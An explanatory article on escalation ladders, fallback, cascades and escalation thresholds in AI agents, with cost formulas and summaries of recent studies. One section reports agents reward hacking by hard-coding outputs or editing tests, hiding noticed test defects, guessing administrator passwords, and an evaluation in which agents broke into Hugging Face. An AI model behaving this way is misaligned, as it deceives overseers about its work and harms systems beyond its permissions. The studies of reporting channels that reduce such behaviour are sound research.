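# Escalation ladders and fallback policies in AI agents

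## What an escalation ladder is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, reading what they return and choosing the next action. Agents often fail to finish. A search comes back empty, a payment service times out, an answer fails a check, or the task needs an approval the agent can't give. The simplest response is to stop, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the ability to halt and return control to the user as a core characteristic of agents. A builder who wants a less abrupt response writes a script in which the agent tries again, then tries another tool, then calls a stronger model, and finally asks a person.

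An escalation ladder is a scripted sequence of steps that an agent works through when it cannot finish a task. IT departments use the same approach for their staff. Atlassian's *What is an escalation policy?* describes a document that sets out who receives an alert, who takes over the incident if that person is unavailable or cannot resolve it, and how the handoff happens. Much of this applies to agents, but an engineer usually notices when she is stuck, whereas a scripted agent moves to the next step only under conditions that someone specified in advance.

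### The terms

A step is one position on the ladder, with its own cost, abilities and permissions. In an agent that answers employees' questions about leave, the first step might be a small model with a search tool, and the next might be a member of the HR department. The person is slower and costs more, but can also approve the leave.

The trigger is the condition that ends one step and starts the next. It can be a count. Claude Code, for example, goes back to manual approvals after its safety classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If a system attaches a confidence score to each answer, the trigger can also be a score below a set threshold. An answer with a confidence of 0.6 goes to the next step if the threshold is 0.7, but to the customer if the threshold is 0.5.

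Escalation means passing a task to a step that is meant to have more capability or authority, as when a small model hands a tax question to a larger one, or the larger one hands it to an accountant. Fallback means passing a task to a substitute because the preferred step failed, declined or is unavailable, as when the larger model's servers are down and the small model answers the tax question after all. Some developers build fallback in as an ordered list. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers retrying a refused request on another model, and Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, accepts up to three such substitutes. The answer should be at least as good after an escalation, but it may well be worse after a fallback, and the user may need to know that.

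Routing is a choice among models, and a cascade is an escalation ladder made only of models. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes them by when the decision happens. A router picks one model based on the request, before any model has answered. It might send a question about opening hours to a cheap model and a contract clause to an expensive one. A cascade sends both to the cheap model first, evaluates each answer, and calls the expensive model only if the answer looks insufficient. The cascade's decision uses more information because it follows an attempt, but that attempt has already cost money. The survey notes that production systems often combine the two.

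Most ladders have a fixed order. An adaptive policy instead chooses the next step based on what the agent has observed so far. In *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), for example, the policy can either stop or call any model it has not yet used at each decision. One request may end after a single answer from a cheap model, while another skips the models in the middle of the list. A conventional cascade can also stop early, but it cannot choose which model comes next.

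### Four things a next step can add

The next step on an escalation ladder can add another attempt, more ability, more information or more authority. A step that adds one of these need not add the others, so the steps don't necessarily form a single scale on which each is better than the one below it.

Of the possible responses to a failure, trying again uses the fewest resources. Tools fail for a moment and then recover, and a language model may produce a different answer on a second run, so a plain repeat sometimes succeeds. When a stronger model succeeds where a weaker one failed, part of the gain may therefore come from having had a second try. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examines a ladder that illustrates this. A model first attempts a problem at its lowest reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much work it does before answering, and after a failure it gets one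 fresh attempt at the highest. The ladder keeps every success from the low setting, so it solves every problem that either setting solves. It can never do worse than the high setting alone, and it may do better merely because it had two chances. To account for this, the paper includes a control study on 113 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark in which every policy makes one attempt and at most one retry. The paper's analysis also assumes a reliable outside verdict on whether the first answer was correct, which an agent in service seldom has.

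Giving a model more information can rescue a failing step without switching to another model. Ray (2026), in *Agent Capsules*, describes software that saves money by merging the calls of several cooperating agents into one. One small model, Claude Haiku, stopped using its tools when its agents shared a merged call. When Ray gave each agent a separate round of tool use before the merged call, the quality score of the research work rose from 0.525 to 0.708. The model had been capable of better work but had lacked the material for it. Longer prompts do not always help, however. When Ray had each agent write out a full analysis before the merge, using a larger model, Claude Sonnet, the score rose by 0.084 for one group of agents but fell from 0.742 to 0.675 for another. Ray attributes the drop to the merged call having more text to compress.

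Authority is the addition that builders most easily confuse with ability. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can build a valid request to a stockbroker but has no permission to place the order. A more capable model in the same position would have no more permission. IT service management makes a similar distinction. EGI's glossary entry *Escalation*, taken from the FitSM standard, separates hierarchical escalation, to someone with more authority, from functional escalation, to someone with different competencies or privileges. This definition groups competencies with privileges, but they are worth separating for an agent because a privilege, unlike a competence, is a setting that somebody can change in a minute.

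A person at the top of a ladder may add all four at once, which makes asking a person a good catch-all but hides which of the four the agent lacked. If a support worker resolves most escalated cases by looking up a delivery date, the agent needed a database connection. If she resolves them by clicking "approve", the agent may have needed a higher spending limit, or the business may want a person to approve them. Builders can tell these situations apart by noting beside each step which of the four it adds.

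### Writing a ladder down

A usable description of a ladder has six entries. The first two are the steps in order and the trigger that ends each one. The third is a limit on attempts, since an agent without one can repeat a hopeless call until the money runs out. The fourth is what passes to the next step, which may be the bare request, the failed answer, a summary or the full record. The fifth is what happens when the next step is unavailable, because a model can be offline or a support desk closed. The sixth is the condition under which work returns to a cheaper step. Builders are perhaps most likely to forget this last entry, and without it work drifts towards the most expensive step.

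Three scripted systems show how much the entries can differ. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) presents an orchestrator, the layer of code that runs a model and its tools, with a fixed set of repairs. Agent Capsules is Ray's system for merging calls. Fin is a commercial customer-service agent. The information about it here comes from its maker: Intercom's help page *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Intercom's developer page *Escalate to a human*, and Fin's article *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it*, by the company's head of customer support.

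| Entry | Self-healing orchestrator | Agent Capsules | Fin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Local repair (fix arguments, retry, search again, swap tool); then a new plan, a partial answer, a stronger model or a person, or a stop | One merged call; separate tool use, then one merged call; separate calls in sequence | Fin; a human teammate |
| Trigger | A failure signal, such as a timeout or a checker's rejection | Two consecutive average quality readings below a floor | A clear request for a person, strong frustration, or a loop |
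| Limit on attempts | Separate budgets for retries, new plans, tool swaps, stronger models, time and cost | Two low readings per step | Never two offers of a person in a row; the next trigger hands over at once |
| What passes on | Current state, failure signal, likely cause, remaining budget | A new setting for the next run | By default, a summary as an internal note |
| If the next step is absent | A partial answer with a warning, if that is safe; otherwise escalate or stop | If every merged form fails, a return to ordinary separate calls | No offer of a person; the conversation ends with a "get more help" outcome |
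| Way back down | The plan resumes after a repair; spent budget stays spent | One step back after five consecutive good readings | None after a handover, which closes Fin's conversation |

### Repairs from a fixed table

Babu and Agrawal's orchestrator sorts each failure into one of eight classes and looks up the repair. After a timeout, it waits and retries, then tries an equivalent tool. It rewrites malformed arguments, replaces outdated documents through a new search, and checks contradictory evidence against an independent source. The order in which it prefers repairs forms the ladder. It makes a small local repair as long as the failure is narrow and the rest of the work is still trustworthy. It turns to new plans, stronger models and people only when local repair cannot fix the failure or when a budget runs out, and failed repairs count against that budget too.

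Babu and Agrawal tested this on 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools, injecting faults at varying rates. The orchestrator completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for an agent that only retried and 93.8% for one that replanned from scratch after each failure. The gap was widest when each method had one recovery attempt, with completion rates of 94.0% for the orchestrator, 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning. With five attempts, the rates were nearly equal, at 100%, 99.2% and 99.3%. These results suggest that choosing the right repair matters most when an agent has few recovery attempts.

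In runs where a fault occurred, the orchestrator recovered every case of outdated context, and plain retrying recovered 73.1% of them. The second figure is surprisingly high, since searching an outdated index again should return the same outdated document. The likely reason is that the benchmark draws its faults afresh on each recovery attempt, so a retry can succeed by chance. Plain retrying would probably do worse on a real outdated index. The orchestrator's lowest recovery rate was 75.3%, for unavailable tools.

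Other parts of the test favor the orchestrator. Babu and Agrawal acknowledge that they wrote both the tasks and the table of repairs. In a separate experiment, the tools returned wrong but plausible results with no error signal. When the orchestrator's checker was off, 17.6% of the answers it returned as finished were wrong, and none were when the checker was on. But the checker used the tasks' own success criteria, which amounts to being given a description of a right answer. A small trial of 90 runs with a live model did not distinguish the methods, because each completed every task. The cost measure counts calls to tools, models and the checker but not human time, so the experiments give little guidance on when to bring in the person at the end of the ladder.

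### Moving up after two bad readings

The steps in Ray's ladder are different ways of calling the same model. A pipeline normally gives each agent its own call. Merging several agents into one call saves 35–87% of tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, but can lower quality. Moving up the ladder means merging less, giving up some of the savings to recover quality. The middle step, with separate tool use, saves 16–72%, and separate calls in sequence save at most 8% unless the prompt also asks for brevity.

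A stronger model grades each output from 0 to 1 for factual completeness, depth of reasoning and coherence. The controller keeps a running average of recent grades, over ten runs by default, and compares it with a floor of 0.75. Two consecutive averages below the floor move the group of agents up one step, and five consecutive averages above it move the group back. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd grade. The new setting applies from the next run, so the ladder doesn't fix the output that scored badly. This makes it better suited to a pipeline that runs a thousand times a day than to a single customer request.

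Ray tested a single group of code-review agents on Claude Sonnet, running them seven times with the ladder on and seven times with it off. The judge's average grade was 0.724 with the ladder and 0.313 without it, and token use was 10% lower with the ladder. The grades do not measure the share of reviews that were correct. The 0.724 average is below the 0.75 floor, but by less than the smallest difference the judge can reliably detect.

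The cause of the gain is less clear. Ray attributes about 0.18 of it to agents getting their tools back, which matches the improvement measured on a different model and a different group, and the rest to the controller settling down. The group used a merged form in five of seven runs with the ladder on, but in only one of seven with it off. The other six runs with the ladder off should have used the ordinary separate calls, which the system treats as its standard of quality, yet the average across all seven was only 0.313, and Ray does not explain why. The test is good evidence that the ladder helped this group, but weak evidence of how much a similar ladder would help elsewhere.

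### Handing over on request, frustration or a loop

Fin's default escalation triggers depend on the customer's behaviour. If a customer clearly asks for a person, Fin hands over the conversation immediately. In other cases it usually offers a handover first, such as when a customer has repeated herself across three turns or has typed "agent" without making clear what she wants. If a customer is angry, Fin may try to solve the problem before offering a handover. Intercom says this is intentional because escalating early makes the agent less effective.

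None of these defaults measures whether Fin's answer was right, so a customer who calmly accepts a wrong answer triggers none of them. Businesses can add their own rules based on data such as order value, or written guidance for situations that no data field captures. A rule can also have Fin ask a colleague for input when its confidence is below a threshold. Fin keeps the conversation but holds its draft until the colleague replies. At the highest setting, it always asks. If nobody answers, Fin keeps waiting, sends its draft or hands over the conversation, depending on what the business chose beforehand.

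According to Fin's article, rules and guidance can prevent an escalation as easily as cause one, but the company's help page says Fin might not follow an instruction not to transfer a customer who clearly asks for a person. The help page is the better guide for builders because it is more specific. Both sources say that most customers accept an offer of a person even when the agent could have solved the problem, though neither gives a figure. If so, the offer itself triggers escalations.

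The article also describes how a whole topic can move back down the ladder. While prices were changing often, the company sent all pricing and billing questions to its staff, wrote better reference material, and later returned those questions to Fin.

### A refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop has to decide for each refund request whether to give the customer money back, and how much. The shop's escalation ladder has a small model, a strong model and a person.

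| Step | Right on | Cost per request | Cost of 1,000 requests | Wrong decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80% | $0.01 | $10 | 200 |
| Strong model | 90% | $0.10 | $100 | 100 |
| Person | 97% | $5 | $5,000 | 30 |

The strong model adds another attempt and more ability. The person may also add information, by calling the warehouse, and authority to make exceptions to the shop's rules. One decision by the person costs as much as 50 by the strong model or 500 by the small one.

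Each row describes a step handling every request alone. In a ladder, the strong model receives only the requests that the small model escalates, which are likely to be harder than average. The value of the second step depends on the strong model's success rate on those requests, which the table does not give.

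## Deciding when a step should give up

A step that has produced a result can wrongly keep an incorrect one (a false acceptance) or pass the task on even though its answer was right (a needless escalation). A stricter trigger reduces false acceptances but increases needless escalations, so the best setting depends on how serious each mistake is.

### The rule for one decision

Suppose the current step's answer is right with probability p, and the next step's answer would be right with probability q. A wrong answer costs L, and passing the task on costs g. Keeping the answer then costs (1 − p)L on average. Passing the task on costs g + (1 − q)L, because the next step can be wrong too. Passing on is cheaper when

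g + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L,

and rearranging this gives

p < q − g/L.

The right-hand side is the threshold. It equals the next step's chance of being right minus the ratio of the cost of passing the task on to the loss from an error.

In the refund example, suppose a wrong decision costs the shop $40 on average. The person is right on 97% of requests and costs $5 per request, so the threshold is 0.97 − 5/40, or 84.5%. If the small model's decision has an 80% chance of being right, keeping it costs $8.00 on average (20% of $40), while asking the person costs $6.20 ($5 plus 3% of $40), so the request should go to the person. At 90%, keeping the decision costs $4.00, so asking the person would waste their time.

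The formula treats the next step's answer as final. If the strong model can send a request on to the person, passing it to the strong model may be worth somewhat more than the formula shows.

### Measuring the next step on the cases it receives

The strong model's average accuracy of 90% gives a threshold of 0.90 − 0.10/40, or 89.75%. That is probably too high for the harder requests that the small model passes on. Whatever makes a request hard for one model, such as a missing receipt or a contradictory order history, often makes it hard for another. This tendency is called shared difficulty. If it means the strong model is right on only 79% of the requests it receives, the threshold drops to 78.75%.

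Those eleven points can reverse a decision. If the small model has an 82% chance of getting a request right, keeping its decision costs $7.20 on average. A builder who relies on the 90% figure expects to pay $4.10 by passing the request on, and so save $3.10. But the strong model is right only 79% of the time, so passing the request on actually costs $8.50. The shop loses $1.30 on each such request and makes more wrong decisions.

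To measure q, a builder has to run the next step on a sample of the cases the current step passed on and compare the results with known correct answers. q has to be measured again when the threshold changes, because a higher threshold also passes on easier requests. With enough data, the builder should measure q separately for each band of confidence. An average of 79% could combine 85% on borderline requests with 60% on the hardest, and a small change in the threshold affects only the borderline requests. If the person's 97% comes from ordinary requests, it also needs to be checked on the cases passed on to them.

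Escalation may not help if the models struggle with the same queries. In simulations in *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), cascades of more than two models gained accuracy on four of five benchmarks when the confidence scores reflected only the current model's errors. The gains did not persist when the scores also reflected difficulty common to all the models. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) is somewhat reassuring, because in its cascades the small model's decisions to pass a query on covaried far more strongly with its own errors than with the big model's. But covariance stays small for any model that seldom errs. Even if the big model's error rate doubled from 5% to 10% on the passed queries, the covariance would be small, so shared difficulty is still worth measuring.

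The threshold also depends on the stakes, and the price of the next step determines how strongly. The table applies the rule to refund decisions where errors cost different amounts.

| Loss from an error | Threshold for asking the person (97% right, $5) | Threshold for calling the strong model (79% right, $0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 47% | 78% |
| $40 | 84.5% | 78.75% |
| $400 | 95.75% | 78.98% |

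The strong model is so cheap that the decision to escalate to it depends almost entirely on its accuracy on the hard cases. The decision to escalate to a person depends mostly on how much an error would cost, and a review is never worth its cost when that amount is less than about $5. A shop that handles both $10 and $400 refunds therefore needs more than one threshold for escalating to staff, but could use a single threshold for escalating to the strong model.

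### Thresholds that language models apply by default

A builder can compute the threshold in code or let the model decide when to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how models decide. Their theory assumes that the person is always right, so q equals 1 and the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of a review's labour cost to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. For the refund shop, this formula gives 87.5% instead of 84.5% because it leaves out the person's errors.

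They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimate of its own accuracy shifts the threshold by the same amount. An agent that overstates its chances by 10 points and applies a threshold of 84.5% in effect keeps everything with a true chance of success above 74.5%. The average cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent is too confident or too cautious.

The experiments covered eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models made yes-or-no predictions about recorded human decisions. They had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as a robustness check.

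Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a sentence on how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. For a loan, the model might read that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then gave a prediction and a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, the model got its prediction back and had to either act on it or escalate. The experimenters supplied the accuracy so they could see how each model's escalation rate changed with a known chance of being right.

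Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but overall escalation rates differed widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which the line crossed an escalation rate of 50%, which they call the model's implicit threshold. It ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A value over 100% means the fitted line stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy. Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one (81% against 56%), but GPT-5-mini had a far lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano (53% against 91%).

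The baseline prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. Several of the curves also rose and fell, so a single number summarizes them only roughly. Still, swapping models without changing the prompt could turn an agent that rarely asks into one that nearly always does.

To estimate each model's implicit confidence in its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the sentence stating that accuracy and recorded how often the model escalated. They then found the stated accuracy that had earlier produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it ranged from 38 points too low on some loan cases to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.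 Because the method infers confidence only from escalation rates, it can't distinguish a change in confidence from any other effect of removing the sentence.

Telling the models in an added sentence that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating helped some more than others. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the better choice, which was to escalate when the stated accuracy was below 75% and to act when it was above.

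| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Without extended reasoning, Qwen made almost no use of the costs. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, so its choices did not improve. Each change helped GPT-5-mini on its own, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest setting still allows some reasoning. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight on a calculation that takes one line of code.

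Fine-tuning (further training on examples) removed nearly all the remaining errors. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the prompt, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made one error, on a case where the two costs were equal, and scored 100% on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

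This result depends on the prompt supplying the accuracy. When the prompt omitted it, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. Even that score overstates the model's ability, because almost any estimate leads to the right choice at extreme cost ratios. At a ratio of four, the score was between 48% and 68%. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate p, which is the harder part in deployment.

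The study has other limits. All its tasks have two possible answers, whereas an agent often chooses among many actions. The costs are known and fixed. The study also counts the recorded human decision as correct, so escalating to a person can never produce an error. These limits affect the exact thresholds more than the main practical conclusion that builders need to measure a model's escalation behavior before relying on it.

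### When a confidence score is enough

To apply the rule in code, a builder needs an estimate of p for each case, usually from a confidence score. Calibration is how well that score matches how often the answers are right. If answers scored 0.9 are right 80% of the time, the score is badly calibrated, but the builder can correct it by using the measured rate of 0.8 instead.

Poor ranking is harder to repair. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a cheap judging model's AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of seven sets of judgments. On the seventh it was 0.49, which made the score useless for deciding what to pass on to the fallback judge. The fallback judge was also most likely to repeat the errors that the model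 was most confident about. A higher threshold would pass on more of these errors, but the fallback judge would often return the same wrong verdict.

A model's ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct can matter more than its accuracy. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, the cascades that began with Llama 3.1 405B performed best because it was better at checking its own answers, even though it did poorly by itself. A system that can only rank tasks by uncertainty can still set a threshold by choosing what share of them to pass on. *LEASH* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, and checks the agent's uncertainty again at each action. The share should reflect the costs, or the system will pass on the same proportion of trivial and expensive tasks.

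Even a perfect estimate of p doesn't account for the next step's chance of success. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved that the best rule for two models passes a request to the second model when its chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call. This is the refund rule with a separate q for each request.

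A threshold on the first model's confidence ignores the second model. It still does as well as a rule that accounts for both models if ranking cases by how unreliable the first model is gives the same order as ranking them by how much the second model would help. The two rankings match when the second model is equally reliable on every case. If the second model is always right, the rule that accounts for both becomes Chow's rule, a 1970 result on when a classifier should decline to answer. Chow's rule has the same form as the threshold that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use.

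Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the first model's confidence misleads, and tested each with image classifiers:

- The second model is a specialist. Their example was a general classifier followed by one trained mostly on pictures of dogs. The general model's low confidence sent the specialist pictures of other things, on which it was worse. A refund agent would have this problem if it sent every doubtful request to a model trained only on card disputes.
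- The correct answers are partly random. The experimenters gave random labels to the training images in some classes, so neither model could do well on them. The first model's confidence was low there, and the cascade paid for second opinions that were no better. Something similar happens when a shop's own staff disagree about what its refund policy means.
- The cases in service differ from those in training. The two classifiers trained on many images of some classes and few of others, then faced equal numbers of each. The larger one coped better with the rare classes, which the first model's confidence did not reveal. A new returns policy could have this effect on a refund agent.

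They tested a small additional network as a remedy. Using a sample that both models had answered, it learned to predict from the first model's output where the second model would do better. In service, the cascade needed only the first model and this network to decide whether to pass an image on. In all three situations, the network gave higher accuracy than the first model's confidence did for the same share of images passed on. It added little when the second model was a good generalist, and in one test it fitted its training sample closely but did poorly on new images.

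The proof applies to any pair of steps, including a model and a person. The experiments cover only image classifiers, so they don't show how often these situations arise with language models. A builder can check this most simply by comparing both steps' accuracy on the low-confidence cases for each type of request. If the next step does worse on some type, those requests should not go to it, however low the first step's confidence is.

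### Fixed counts of attempts

Many agents rely on a count of attempts, which is easier to set up than a confidence score. The limits vary widely. Of the five agents compared in *PAST-Bench* (2026), one stops after 30 rounds of its loop, two after 50, and one after 100, while the fifth has only a time limit. The number of retries for a failed model call ranges from none to three.

A fixed limit on retries works well when each failure lowers the chance of success in a predictable way. Suppose that 30% of the errors from the refund shop's payment service are lasting outages, and that each retry has a 50% chance of working for the rest. The first retry then succeeds 35% of the time. Each failure makes a lasting outage more likely, so the chance falls to 27% for the second retry and 18% for the third. If a retry costs $1 in delay and a success saves a $5 handover to the person, the second retry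 is worth about $1.35 and the third only about 90 cents, so the agent should retry twice and then move on. This limit, like the threshold, comes from weighing costs.

In longer tasks, the number of turns is a poor indicator of whether the work is going well. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) at first stopped its coding agent after 60 turns. Of the 112 runs that hit this limit, 108 finished when rerun with a limit of 120. The lower limit had mostly cut off runs with brief task descriptions, which took more turns. The model solved each of the five tasks in at least 86% of runs, so most of the interrupted work was probably sound. On harder tasks, a run that is still going at turn 60 may be less worth continuing.

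The opposite problem is an agent that keeps working after its task has become impossible. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to repair software and then blocked the work, for example by making the source folder read-only. When only outside help could remove the block, the agents on average had enough evidence to know this after about 7.5 steps, but then made another 38.9 tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. A lower limit would have saved some of that effort, but would also have stopped more of the runs that could still succeed. With the 80-step limit, 98.5% of the runs with no block or only a temporary one finished in time.

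Agents can instead be asked to forecast whether they will succeed, but they predict failure late. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four environments, then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more budget it needed, or whether the task had become impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth.

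Late warnings can still save money. When Lin and colleagues simulated stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible, failed runs used 28–64% fewer tokens, but the overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If each lost success cost $40, as a wrong refund does, that drop would cost $0.64 to $1.68 per task, far more than a call to the strong model. Most of that loss may disappear if the stopped task moves to another step that can finish it.

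Agents still need a hard limit as a backstop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that this limit has to cover every path on which the agent can loop. It can be generous, such as the 250 steps and two hours per task in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), if another trigger catches stuck work earlier. That trigger can be a specific pattern of errors or a confidence score that has proved reliable.

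### Giving the agent a way to report a problem

A trigger is of little use if the agent has no accepted way to pass the task on. Coding agents that cannot pass a test honestly sometimes write the expected outputs into the program or edit the test file, which researchers call reward hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns.

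*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested whether a reporting tool would lead agents to disclose such defects. The experiment used nine programming problems with faulty tests. Most of the tests rejected valid solutions that differed from a single stored answer, and some contained wrong data. The problems were solvable, but an honest solution could fail the tests. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions, for 360 runs per condition.

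The reporting tool was a short form addressed to a human reviewer, with fields for the type of issue, an assessment of the problem, the approaches tried and a recommendation. The policy document prohibited practices such as changing tests and hard-coding expected outputs. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if a judging model found a hard-coded answer in the final code, or if the run had changed a test file.

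| Condition | Instructions in a conflict | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | None | 23.6% |
| Short instruction in the prompt | Do not complete the task | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | Report instead of submitting a manipulated solution | 15.0% |
| Policy | Do not complete the task | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | Escalate | 5.3% |

Offering the reporting tool alone reduced reward hacking by about a third, but agents used it in only 16.4% of those runs. When they were also given the policy, they used it in 26.4%. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the actual defect, and only two came from runs that also involved reward hacking. So a reporting channel leads some agents to disclose a faulty task, and it works better with a clear rule about when to use it.

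Agents often noticed possible problems with the tests but didn't mention them in their submissions. Across all five conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but mentioned one in the submitted solution in only 213. Agents used the tool to report some of these concerns, along with others that monitoring had missed. In the two conditions with the tool, monitoring alone identified the defect in 38.2% of runs, and monitoring plus reports did so in 48.3%.

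Agents did not seem to use reporting as an excuse to give up. They solved 50.6% of problems without any intervention and 52.5% with both the policy and the tool, although the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about ten points. With both measures in place, six of the eight models had no reward hacking, and every remaining case came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reward hacked twice as often with the short instruction as with no intervention (48.9% against 24.4%).

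The design leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. The prompt that introduced the tool also told agents that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests, so the results don't separate the effect of having a channel from the effect of that advice. The prompt for the combined condition also replaced "do not complete the task" with an instruction to escalate. The study used only nine problems, and their baseline rates of reward hacking ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. Gomez selected models with a baseline rate of at least 8% and, for most of them, reused the selection runs as the baseline, which may have made it slightly too high. None of this seems large enough to explain a fall from 23.6% to 5.3%, but the size of the effect may differ on other tasks.

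Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in their blocked repair tasks. Their agents could already end a run honestly by marking the work as unverified. When they also had a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it, the share of stuck runs that reached the 80-step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with unsafe requests after the evidence was available, such as guessing an administrator's password, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool also caused some needless escalations. In ten runs, an agent handed over an untouched task because of a fault that cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults dropped from 70.1% to 63.7%.

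Another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, used the tool in only 19.7% of stuck runs. For this model, Chen and colleagues added code that checks for certain combinations of errors, such as a denied edit, a file owned by the administrator and a refused permission change. When it finds one, it prompts the model to review what it can still do and offers a partly completed report. On a separate set of tasks, this raised the share of stuck runs that the model escalated from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the block after each accepted escalation, and the share of tasks the model completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

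## Choosing the number and order of steps

Builders usually arrange a ladder from the cheapest step to the most expensive, but that order can cost more than the reverse. Suppose that an agent can tell immediately whether a step has succeeded and that the steps succeed or fail independently. Step A costs 1 and succeeds on 20% of tasks, while step B costs 3 and succeeds on 90%. If A goes first, the agent always runs A and runs B on the 80% of tasks where A fails, so the average cost is 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. If B goes first, the average cost is 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1. B should go first here because it lowers the average cost and both orders solve the same 92% of tasks, since a task stays unsolved only when both steps fail.

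### The cost-over-success rule

The general rule is to run steps in rising order of cost divided by chance of success. This ratio is the price of one success, which is 5 for A and 3.33 for B. If c is a step's cost and p its chance of success, starting with A is cheaper when

c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B < c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A,

which simplifies to

c_A/p_A < c_B/p_B.

The same comparison works for any two adjacent steps on a longer ladder, because swapping them doesn't change how often the steps before or after them run. A builder can therefore keep swapping adjacent steps that are in the wrong order until the ratios rise from the first step to the last.

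A very cheap step can go first even if it rarely works. If a small model costs a tenth as much as a strong model that succeeds 90% of the time, the small model belongs first as long as it succeeds more than 9% of the time. This is why ordering models by price often gives the right order. In the refund example, the ratios are about 1 cent for the small model, 11 cents for the strong one and $5.15 for the person, the same order as their prices. The rule is more likely to give a different order from price when costs are close together, as they may be for two search tools.

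The ratio also helps in deciding how many steps to have. On 1,000 tasks, B alone costs 3,000 and solves 900. Adding A as a second step costs another 100 and solves 20 more, or 5 per additional task solved. A is worth keeping only if solving a task is worth more than 5.

### The search problem behind the rule

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a more general problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a known fee for opening it. She opens as many as she likes, one at a time, and keeps the best reward. Weitzman assigned each box a reservation price, the certain reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

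If delay doesn't matter, the reservation price z of a box with fee c and unknown reward x satisfies

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where E stands for the average. When the box holds either a reward R, with probability p, or nothing, the right-hand side is p(R − z), so z = R − c/p. If R is the same for every box, the highest reservation price belongs to the box with the lowest c/p, which is the cost-over-success rule. Weitzman noted that this special case was already well known as the best way to look for a lost object.

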